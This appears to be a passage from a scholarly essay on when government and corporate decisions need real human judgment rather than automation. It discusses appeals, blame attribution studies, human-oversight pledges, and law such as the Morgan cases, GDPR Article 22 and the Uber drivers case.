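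Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also think that human and machine decisions differ in kind. In their view, data about someone's life often shows what she did without her reasons. A database might record that Ruth missed an interview but not that she was in the hospital. However, they were writing about systems that rely heavily on quantifiable data, and their point is less true of a tool that can read a hearing transcript or a claimant's letter.

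People generalise too. The official who decided that Ana could have phoned probably relied on general knowledge about hospitals and phones, and perhaps on other claimants' excuses. Huq doubts that machines use only evidence about groups while humans always have evidence about the individual. If individual justice rules out all generalisation, Ana did not receive it from the official either.

The law determines whether a case has individual merits to assess. Huq contrasts a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, which fixes in advance which fact matters, with an instruction to drive reasonably, which lets a driver explain herself. If Ruth's office had refused her because her savings were over a fixed limit, an official would have had nothing to weigh, but an official can weigh whether she had a "good reason". Huq suggests that applying such a standard thousands of times may produce detailed rules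 that cover nearly everything a claimant could raise. That is plausible for common excuses, but someone with an unusual one would still need a decision-maker who can recognise that the usual rules do not fit.

Evidence about other people raises a separate problem when a decision accuses someone. A fraud score based on how similar claimants behaved could be the same whether or not Ruth was honest. Huq discusses an argument by the philosophers Enoch, Spectre and Fisher that penalties based on such evidence do not deter, since behaving well would not have changed the evidence. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's, and that governments use machine learning mostly to make predictions rather than to assign blame. This reply works better for bail than for benefits, where refusing a claim as fraudulent comes close to calling the claimant a liar. Huq accepts that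 machines may be unsuitable for decisions mainly meant to assign blame.

### A procedure people could accept

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, start from a real case that resembles Ruth's. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The judge consulted a report that included a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, although its maker had warned against using it for sentencing. Loomis may well have received the same sentence without the report. Racial bias did not explain what was wrong either, because the tool appeared to disadvantage black defendants and Loomis was white. Rubel and colleagues argue that the court wronged him, without necessarily harming him, because he could not understand how the tool assessed him or use that understanding to make his case.

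They argue more generally that respecting people means treating them according to procedures they could reasonably endorse. They apply this to IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C., used to identify and fire teachers with low scores. Much of a teacher's score came from students' test results, and the American Statistical Association has warned that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in such results. Teachers could not reasonably endorse a system this unreliable, especially with their jobs at stake, or one that blamed them for things outside their control, such as their students' poverty or a classroom without air conditioning.

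These are good reasons to object to IMPACT, but none of them requires a human to decide. They would also apply to a head teacher who fired people on unreliable hunches, and might not apply to a reliable program whose decisions were explained. In the strict version, Ana's official and Ruth's program are equally reliable, and the women are held responsible for the same things. Ana also knows no more than Ruth about how her agency reached its decision, so if the secrecy is disrespectful, it is disrespectful to both.

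The argument would favour Ana's office if nobody could reasonably accept a machine's decision on a matter this important, but some people might prefer one. Huq points out that going before an official can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger examines your failings and may come to dislike you. Ruth might be glad that no official read about her mother's illness. Respect gives her a strong claim to a sound procedure she can understand, but a much weaker claim to a human one.

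### Someone who can answer for the decision

If Ana could ask why her agency refused her, the official could say what she had thought about the letter and either defend that judgment or admit that it was wrong. Nobody at Ruth's office could do this, because an employee who studied the program and explained its output would be explaining a judgment that she had not made. The argument from answerability is that people deserve someone who can give the reasons for a serious decision and take responsibility for it, and that only a person who really made the decision can do both.

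Defenders of automation can reply that the agency is answerable, because its head chose the program and can explain the program's mistakes, correct them and compensate people for them. They can add that human explanations are not always reliable, since people may invent reasons after the fact. Huq also observes that the state often gives no reasons at all, for example when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal.

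The agency's head can defend the choice of program, but that is not the same as defending the refusal of Ruth's claim. The head may never have considered whether visiting a sick mother is a good reason to miss an interview. At Ana's office, somebody did consider this and thought it was not. Even in the strict version, the best account of Ruth's loss seems to be that nobody was ever convinced that refusing her was right. That loss matters if the decision calls for a moral judgment, but it is trivial if someone only has to compare her savings with a limit.

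An agency could make up for part of the loss later. If Ruth complained and an official with real authority reconsidered her claim, that official could answer for the new decision but not for the original one. Nevada's referee is in a more awkward position because she signs the original decision. If she adopts the tool's analysis without examining it, she is signing reasons she hasn't weighed.

### The case for a better machine

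Huq doubts that any of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision, and tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. Huq would also require it to respect due process, privacy and equality, but leaves the details to later work. On this view, Ruth has no complaint in the strict version. In the weak version, the agency should improve the program so that it can consider what a nurse would have said on the phone.

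Huq argues that human review can do harm as well as good. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq considers what would happen if everyone could demand such a review. Some of the people asking would have been refused in error, as Taylor was, but others would have been refused correctly, and a reviewer could not always tell them apart. Those who appealed might also be the wealthier or better informed claimants rather than those with the best cases.

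Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrongly. Fifteen of the people it wrongly refused ask an official to reconsider, as do 100 it refused correctly. If she grants 12 of the 15 valid claims and 15 of the 100 invalid ones, she corrects 12 mistakes and makes 15 new ones. Huq is right that the new mistakes do harm, since the money could have gone to someone in need. But if refusing someone who qualifies is twice as bad as paying someone who does not, her review still does more good than harm.

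Huq also discusses the US federal sentencing guidelines, which the Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. Huq treats the guidelines as a very simple algorithm and judges' new freedom to depart from them as a human override. After the ruling, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and some studies also found wider racial disparities. As Huq acknowledges, differences alone do not prove that the sentences got worse, but they do show that more human authority can make similar people's sentences depend more on who judges them.

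Yet Huq considers machines unsuitable where there is nothing measurable to predict or where a decision has a moral component. Whether a hospital visit is a good reason to miss an interview looks like a moral question, so under Huq's own limits a human may have to decide Ruth's claim. Huq and Binns therefore disagree less about her than their conclusions suggest. How far they disagree about other cases depends largely on how many official decisions really involve moral judgment and how many only appear to.

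In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese reviews Huq's article and presents the alternative as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. A closely related view is that only accuracy and a chance to appeal matter, but this leaves open who hears the appeal. If a person with real authority hears it, the view still relies on human authority, only at a later stage. Many governments favour something similar. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed a right to have people with final authority review important decisions by AI. If a second program hears the appeal, the view does require only accuracy and appeal, and Ruth could go through the whole process without anyone judging her reason.

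### What each human role needs

The human's job differs between these arguments, and sometimes it does not require her to decide anything. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles and urge lawmakers to specify which ones they want a human to play. The table's last column gives the minimum each role requires. "Presence" means that a real person takes part but need not influence the outcome, and "appearance" means only that people believe a person takes part.

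| Role | What the human is there to do | What the role needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adapt a general result to an unusual case | Real authority |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Real authority in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Presence, with insight into how the system decided |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the decision subject | Real authority if respect requires human judgment; presence if it requires a human listener |
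| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Real authority to deserve blame; presence to receive it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | Appearance |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Presence |
| Warm body | Keep a job | Presence |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Presence |

Crootof and colleagues settle some of these entries by holding that a human must be able to change the result to correct errors. They give the example of a doctor who adjusts a risk estimate because the patient refuses blood transfusions. Having this authority does not guarantee that a person will catch every error. An audit in Michigan found that 93% of a system's automated accusations of benefit fraud were wrong, as were 44% of those a human had reviewed.

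Crootof and colleagues require a human in the justificatory role to have insight into the machine's decision but not the power to change it. This is right if justifying means explaining. A well-informed employee could tell Ruth which parts of her letter counted against her, and Ruth could use this to prepare an appeal. But the employee might privately think the refusal was absurd. If Ruth wants reasons that somebody accepted when refusing her, she needs a person with real authority. If the agency only wants to satisfy her, a plausible explanation from someone with no insight might be enough, which is why Crootof and colleagues specify a *genuine* justification.

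They also distinguish a strong and a weak form of the argument from dignity. In the strong form, a human makes a decision more respectful simply by being human. In the weak form, she makes it more respectful by doing something useful, such as considering unusual circumstances or letting the decision subject contest the result. The weak form therefore requires whatever the human's other roles require. It is less clear what the strong form requires. If the insult lies in letting a machine judge a person, a human must actually make the decision, because the presence of an official without authority does not remove the insult. Presence is enough only for a more modest kind of respect, such as a nurse shows by sitting with a patient after software has predicted his death. It is hard to see how the mere appearance of human involvement could show respect, since creating a false impression treats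 the decision subject as someone to be managed.

Accountability has two entries because deserving blame and receiving it are different. Crootof and colleagues think a human can legitimately be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Someone without these can still be a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for a system she could not control. An organisation may find her useful, but she cannot truly answer to Ruth for the decision.

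A person can add friction without having real authority, because a compulsory click delays a system whether or not the person thinks before clicking. Regulators could slow down high-frequency trading, for example, by requiring a human to approve each trade, though a timer would work too if they only want delay. They need a person with real authority if the delay is supposed to give someone a chance to reconsider. Similarly, a clerk in the interface role needs authority only if she is supposed to do more than enter information and pass on the result. If that is all she does, a well-designed website could sometimes replace her.

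The warm body role protects the worker rather than the people affected by the decision. Keeping drivers in automated lorries might save their jobs, but other people on the road could be harmed if the humans cause more accidents. Crootof and colleagues note that professionals often defend their jobs by claiming that they correct errors. If the real aim is to preserve jobs, defending that aim openly would be more honest and would let the public weigh it against any harm to others.

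### Lotteries and more accurate machines

Some decisions are better without human judgment. Suppose a council has ten flats for 100 equally eligible families and draws lots. An official may run the draw, but the lottery would no longer be fair if she could reject a result she disliked. None of the arguments for human authority applies to the draw, because it does not judge any family's merits. The losers aren't responsible for their bad luck, yet they could reasonably endorse the procedure. Rubel and colleagues allow for this kind of exception. They think, for instance, that teachers could accept losing their jobs because the local population had fallen. People still have to decide which families are eligible and whether a lottery is a fair way to choose among them, but those judgments are about the rules rather than a particular family.

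Other decisions do not judge people. Crootof and colleagues think people have little claim to a human decision when an automated defence system shoots down a missile or an algorithm predicts which sewers need maintenance. Insisting on a human decision can also make the results worse. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which gave in to community pressure in 2018 and stopped using a highly effective machine learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgment, which found them at a much lower rate. Residents may have had reasons to distrust the city, but finding defective pipes does not require a person to consider anyone's individual circumstances.

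Human authority is hardest to justify when a machine judges people more accurately than any reviewer could. Suppose Ana's official is wrong about five claims in 100 and Ruth's program about two. The outcomes are then no longer identical, and the official would get 30 more claims wrong in every 1,000. Those extra errors would be very hard to defend when the rule is a fixed savings limit. For a criminal trial, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would still want a jury. Crootof and colleagues think dignity and justification might favour keeping a judge at the centre of sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better.

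However, even a perfect forecast of who will reoffend would not determine how much punishment someone deserves, so better predictions would not make the algorithm better at deciding the whole sentence. In Ruth's case, a program might be better than any official at determining whether she was at the hospital that day, and an official who overruled it on that point would probably make more mistakes. But the official could accept its finding and still decide for herself whether Ruth had a good reason to be there instead of at the interview.

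## What a mismatch does to appeals, blame and public choice

People who are wrong about who made a decision may also respond to it wrongly. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that an appeal fails when a human only appears to be in control, and is misdirected when a human's control is hidden.

### Thwarted and misdirected appeals

Suppose the benefit model refuses a claim, an official's signature appears on the letter, and nobody at the agency can change the result. The claimant thinks she might persuade the official, so she writes to him about her rent and her children. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call the human in such a case a "bait-and-switch", because he calms people's worries without offering a real remedy.

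Her appeal would be just as hopeless if the letter had said that a computer made the decision and that nobody could change it. But she would have known that at once, and could have gone to a charity or a newspaper that week. With the signed letter, she may lose a month first, and she may argue the wrong point. If the model used someone else's wages by mistake, she needs someone to check a record, but if she thinks an official disbelieved her, she may send character references instead. The signature makes her position worse, although most of the harm comes from having nobody to appeal to.

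In content moderation, users can complain about the wrong thing when they don't know that a person made the decision. Suppose a user posts a photograph of a wounded civilian to document an attack, and a social network removes it with a notice that looks automated. She complains that the algorithm cannot tell reporting from gore, and demands that a person look at the photograph. But a moderator has already looked at it, and may have misread the rules, had only eight seconds to decide, or correctly applied a rule that makes no exception for reporting. Neither better software nor a second moderator would change that rule.

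Brennan-Marquez and colleagues find it almost ironic that people blame automation for human moderators' decisions, since real automation might solve the problem. It might do so if the problem is that moderators treat similar posts differently. When a user wrongly blames an algorithm for removing her photograph, her mistake hardly matters if her complaint reaches someone who can restore the photograph. The mistake matters more when thousands of users make it, because they may campaign for more human moderators and leave a bad rule in place.

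### A misleading letter with a full appeal

To separate the harm of the mismatch from the harm of having no remedy, suppose the agency keeps the false signature but lets every refused claimant appeal to an independent tribunal. The tribunal considers the claim afresh, looks for evidence itself and can award the benefit with back pay.

This removes most of the harm to individuals. A claimant who argues the wrong point loses little, because the tribunal will find the error in her wages anyway. But she has to appeal first, and the signature may affect whether she does. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 100 people. If they knew nobody had read their claims, 50 would appeal, but only 40 do because they think an official considered the claims carefully. Ten people then lose their benefit because of the signature, even if the tribunal corrects every error brought to it. The signature could also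 increase appeals, since some people may be quicker to challenge an official than a computer. The agency could avoid the problem by sending every refusal to the tribunal automatically.

Even then, the agency would be deceiving people, which is objectionable in itself. The signatures would also hide the cause of the errors. If the tribunal overturns 300 refusals that carry the names of 40 officials, it will look as though 40 people each made a few mistakes. The agency's critics may demand better training for officials while the same fault in the model produces next year's wrong refusals. A good appeals process protects the people who use it, but it does less for future claimants unless somebody finds out that one model made all 300 decisions.

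### The nearest human takes the blame

When an automated system fails, people often blame the person who seemed to be in charge, even if that person had limited control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology instead.

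One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that a clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

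Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus had begun to replace that type of sensor, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, so only the pilots were left to blame.

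In both cases, the operators' apparent influence did not match their real influence. People who see a pilot at the controls may not realise how little information he is getting from the instruments.

Blaming the operator can still be fair. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver had been glancing down at her lap just before the crash. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) recommends checking whether a role demands too much of operators or gives them conflicting duties before holding them morally responsible. It adds that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue.

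Operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that no dose had been delivered. The blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the error unless patients reported pain, and that the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when they visibly could have intervened and the news spreads before anyone has investigated.

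### How observers divide the blame

Experiments give some support to Elish's idea. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described crashes in which a car with a main driver and a standby driver killed a pedestrian. Each driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, people blamed the human more. A machine main driver's average rating for blame and causal responsibility was 57 when the standby driver was human and 68 when the standby driver was also a machine, although the main driver behaved identically in both cases. The difference disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

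A human's presence can therefore reduce the blame people place on a machine. But the humans in these stories could have prevented the crash, so the experiment does not show how people judge someone who only seemed able to prevent it. People may blame even those with no control. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which participants held passengers in fully automated cars partly responsible, in part because they expected the passengers to foresee possible harm.

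Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar pattern in office work. In four experiments, about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had made an error with loans, without being told which member was at fault. They assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a human colleague, even when they imagined themselves as the human. They did so partly because they thought the AI had less autonomy. If people reason this way, a letter that exaggerates an official's autonomy will probably lead them to blame her more, though the experiments did not test misleading descriptions.

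Participants in those experiments could divide responsibility only between the two team members. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people could also blame the developer, and they blamed the developer more than either the human or the AI. Operators may be at greatest risk of blame when nobody mentions the company that built the system.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an alarm in an Israeli cheese factory that tells an operator when a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. The alarm is right 99.975% of the time. If the operator starts cleaning after a false alarm, detergent ruins about 5,000 shekels' worth of milk. Looking inside the container first costs about 750 shekels in lost production. Even when the operator suspects a false alarm, the chance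 that the container holds milk is only about 0.2%, so the expected loss from cleaning it is about 11 shekels. He therefore does best to obey every alarm, which makes his share of responsibility zero on Douer and Meyer's measure.

The researchers asked five people at the factory about an operator who obeyed a false alarm and ruined a full container. A control-room operator held him only slightly responsible. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held him fully responsible or nearly so, and a production worker largely agreed. The supervisor said he had filled that container himself half an hour earlier, so the operator could have called him. The calculation leaves out this option, which is much cheaper than climbing a ladder to check. But a call would have been worth making only if it cost less than about 11 shekels and the operator had reason to be suspicious. Five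 people at one factory cannot show how common such judgments are, but their answers show how a sensible policy can look like negligence after the one case in thousands where it fails.

How responsible operators feel depends partly on whether they have a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always displayed six actions, but an AI left six, four, two or one of them available. People with one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, while those with two felt as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues warn that this could tempt designers to offer "pseudo-choices". An organisation could add a second, useless button to make an operator feel responsible without giving her more control.

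If a machine cannot pay damages, any blame people assign to it has to be shifted to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

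One juror first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and lowered the company's to 30%. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the damages by the victim's share of the fault, that change would cost the victim $15,000. Of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the company. That percentage is based on the assumption that the company should answer for everything the AI did. If the AI's share should instead be divided in proportion to the other shares, the figure falls to 27%.

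### One system, three remedies

The public also has to decide what to do about a mismatched system, and that decision depends on what people think the system should be like. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues pair each kind of mismatch with three possible ideals.

| Present system | Ideal system | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeuomorphic humanity | Full automation | A chatbot that passes for a person | Disclose that it is a machine |
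| Skeuomorphic humanity | Manifest humanity | Some automated sales calls | Ban the automated version or give a person real authority |
| Skeuomorphic humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity | A care robot that seems human | No change of cell, but people must still settle its goals and design |
| Faux automation | Full automation | Workers who label images of campaign finance records | Finish the automation if possible, and watch the hidden workers' corrections until then |
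| Faux automation | Manifest humanity | Content moderation | Reveal the people who decide |
| Faux automation | Faux automation | No clear case; firing squads are a rough analogy | No change |

Disclosure is enough when the system already works as it should and people only misunderstand how it works. If the claimant ought to have a human decision, telling her that a computer decided corrects her belief but does not give her a human decision. Conversely, hiring more moderators would not correct users' belief that an algorithm removes their posts.

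Three people could know everything about the signed benefit letter and still disagree about the remedy. One thinks the agency is only comparing savings with a fixed limit, which a computer can do, so the letter should say a computer made the decision. Another thinks the rules require moral judgment, so an official should read each claim and have the power to grant it. The third thinks the signature comforts people and should stay. The earlier arguments about comfort and deception are strong objections to the third view, but the first two disagree about what kind of decision a benefit claim is. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that such disagreements are political and call for democratic oversight.

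A mismatch can stop this debate from starting. The public cannot weigh the benefits of a deception it does not know about, and voters who think officials already read every claim have no reason to demand that they do. Faux automation also distorts the choice by leading people to compare their costs with those of a machine that does not exist. For example, a city council might cut its staff because a neighbouring city's software seems to process claims alone, when clerks elsewhere are entering them by hand.

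Elected representatives could make an informed choice even if some individuals remained mistaken. They could learn from an audit or a public register which decisions a model makes, regardless of how the letters look. The harm to public choice therefore depends on whether anyone with power over the system can find out how it works.

### When a human makes a bad system acceptable

Adding a human reviewer can also end a debate about whether a government should use an algorithm at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people usually cannot provide the protection these policies promise, so the policies make flawed systems look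 safe.

Green's examples show how an agency can take credit for an algorithm but avoid blame for it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of software that helps decide what support job seekers get. When the public objected, the service called the software a mere "second opinion" for its staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators were careless, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

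The Wisconsin court that upheld Eric Loomis's sentence also relied on human discretion. It allowed judges to consider the COMPAS score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and noted that Loomis would have received the same sentence without it. Green sees a contradiction here, because there is no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and if they do change sentences, the court needed to ask whether they were good enough to do so.

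Green wants "institutional oversight" instead. Some uses of algorithms, such as facial recognition by the police, would be banned outright. Before adopting an algorithm for other uses, an agency would have to explain in writing why the decision is suited to an algorithm and show that the algorithm is trustworthy. If people are to oversee it, the agency would also have to show that experiments have found they can. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

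One objection is that the evidence about reviewers is more mixed than Green's general conclusion suggests. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did catch many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges. Their success weakens the claim that oversight hardly ever works, but not Green's proposal, because an agency could present such evidence. Green also concedes that better design might help, such as asking people for their own decision before they see the algorithm's. That technique did not help doctors notice a failing AI in the later heart-sound trial.

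A more serious objection is that the new safeguard could fail in the same way as the old one. Councillors who receive a long technical report shortly before a vote may approve the algorithm without understanding it, and their vote would then make it look safer than the official's signature did. Like a reviewer, they would need time, independent advice and a real chance to vote no. Green's approach still has the advantage that the people who choose the system would have to defend their choice publicly before anyone is harmed.

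Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not solve every problem. If a city should not be tracking its residents' faces at all, an official who corrects every false match only makes the tracking more accurate.

### Pledges that humans will keep control

States now make similar promises about AI in general. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Earlier in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent,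 said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America.

An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man is involved in the decision to strike but has little control over it. An army could test whether its officers have control by planting wrong targets in exercises and counting how many the officers reject. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends checking reviewers with this kind of test and recording how often they refer cases upwards.

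Showing that people control a whole system requires other evidence. Inspectors could order a shutdown without warning, time it and check that everything stopped. They could also look at what happened to the last few people who refused to approve something. If those people lost their jobs, the next person has little real power to refuse.

Someone outside the government has to see these results, because a rival state is in much the same position as the benefits claimant. It can see an officer at a console but cannot tell whether she could have said no. Each side has a reason to exaggerate its officers' control and suspect the other of doing the same. But neither will want inspectors near its weapons. The independent checks in Burnham's proposal could help if they extend to such systems, though they may be the hardest part to negotiate. The public accounts of the Shenzhen talks describe a principle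 but no way to verify that states follow it.

A missile defence system may have to fire before anyone can judge the individual shot, so a believable pledge that humans will "always" be in control would list its exceptions and specify who may switch such a system on. A promise of human control also doesn't settle which humans will have it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that when a decision needs human judgment, people almost always care who does the judging and who answers for it. A few generals or company executives could satisfy a pledge of human control even if the public had no way to question or remove them.

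## How law tells a real human decision from a nominal one

Long before computers could make decisions, officials were signing decisions that other people had made. In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order that fixed the maximum rates agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. In it, he claimed "careful consideration of the entire record". The agents sued, alleging that he had not heard or read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from private conversations with his staff. Another official had heard the lawyers' arguments but took no responsibility for the result.

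### The one who decides must hear

The dispute reached the US Supreme Court four times. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Court rejected the idea that Congress had given the power to the department as a whole, so that one official could hear the evidence and another could decide. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Courts defer to an official's findings because they assume he has examined the evidence and reached his own conclusions. Assistants may collect and sift the evidence, and the official may read the arguments instead of listening to them, but he must weigh the evidence himself. The Court also held that the order's account of how the official had decided was not conclusive, and sent the case back so that the agents could try to prove their allegation.

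Under this rule, a benefits official could use a computer model much as the Secretary used his assistants, as long as she weighed the evidence herself. Writing "I have considered your claim" would not prove that she had. But the rule came from a statute that required a "full hearing" in a proceeding much like a trial, which the Court distinguished from ordinary administration, so it probably would not cover many routine decisions on claims.

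By the time of *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Secretary had testified about how he had decided the rates. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistics, and he had "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift". He read the agents' written arguments at home, then discussed the 180 findings his staff had drafted, changed a few of the rates and signed the order. He described it as his "own independent reactions" to the staff's findings.

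The Court agreed with the government that judges should not probe how the Secretary had reached his conclusions, and assumed that he understood the evidence well enough. It still declared the order void, because the staff who drafted the findings had also acted as prosecutors, and the agents had no chance to see the findings or answer them. Five weeks later, when it refused to rehear the case, the Court also objected that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings from his own consideration of the evidence. That is hard to establish without examining how he reached his conclusions, which the Court had said judges should not do.

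The Secretary issued a new order in 1939, and the trial court let the agents' lawyers question him at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the order and ruled that he should never have been questioned this way. Justice Frankfurter wrote that such questioning would destroy a judge's responsibility for a decision, and that officials in a similar role deserve the same respect.

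Courts require an official to consider the evidence, but they normally don't let the losing side question him to find out whether he did. Courts have good reasons for this limit. Without it, agencies would spend much of their time defending old decisions, and officials would soon learn what to say. But the limit also protects an official who signs without reading, as long as the paperwork appears to be in order.

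The 1938 decision offers a partial solution, because a court does not need to ask what the official was thinking to check whether people had a fair chance to respond. In a benefits case, the claimant would see the model's score and the reasons for it before the official decides. She could then point out, for example, that the model had counted someone else's wages. Her reply would give the official evidence that the model did not have, though it would not prove that the official thought about it.

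Courts can also look beyond the stated reason for a decision when they have strong evidence of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said that he had added a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department wanted data to enforce voting rights law. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court concluded that the stated reason seemed "contrived" and sent the decision back. It relied on more than 12,000 pages of internal material and other evidence, without anyone having to question the Secretary.

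Software routinely records this kind of evidence. A log can show that an official confirmed ninety-one refusals in one morning without opening a file. American courts might treat a request for the log like a request for ordinary records. They might instead refuse it, because the questions the Court condemned in 1941 included how thoroughly the Secretary had studied the record.

### The reward for adding a person

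Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Human involvement can therefore determine whether the right applies. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which usually include a right to human intervention.

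The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies an incentive to add a human. If a person takes part in the decision, the article no longer applies, and neither does the duty to explain the logic of the automated decision. Suppose a company refuses 10,000 applications a year. An employee would need over 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to spend 20 minutes on each, but under six hours to click "confirm" every two seconds. If her presence were enough, the company would be exempt in both cases.

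The official European guidance states that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". It requires a reviewer who can change the decision and considers all the relevant data, and it tells organisations to record what the human does and at what stage. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) accordingly treats a decision made without meaningful human intervention as solely automated.

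Spain's regulator, the AEPD, has turned the guidance into a more detailed test. Its *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* recommends asking whether the reviewer has the authority to change the result, the training to evaluate it, enough independence to disagree, and the means to intervene. A reviewer lacks independence if, for example, her employer limits how many decisions she may dispute. She lacks the means if the decision takes effect before she can act, as when a system stops a passenger from boarding a flight. She also lacks the means if she has too little time, as when she must check 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, and would have to read 21 pages a minute.

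These questions resemble Wagner's criteria for spotting a rubber stamp, and they are much stricter than the gate test, which the two-second employee would pass. The guidance is less clear about a careful reviewer who never disagrees with the machine. Its example of someone who routinely applies a machine's results without influencing them could describe either her or a rubber-stamper. Its example of real involvement is more helpful because it describes a reviewer who takes other factors into account. An organisation could show that its reviewer does this by recording what she looked at besides the recommendation, whether or not she followed it.

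### Uber's review team

The Amsterdam courts applied these ideas in the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers. Uber said that a specialised team then investigated each case, following internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, the district court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found the human involvement meaningful.

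In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion. It held that the decisions were solely automated because the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary, Uber had not shown that the review by its team in Kraków was substantial, and there had been no personal contact with the drivers.

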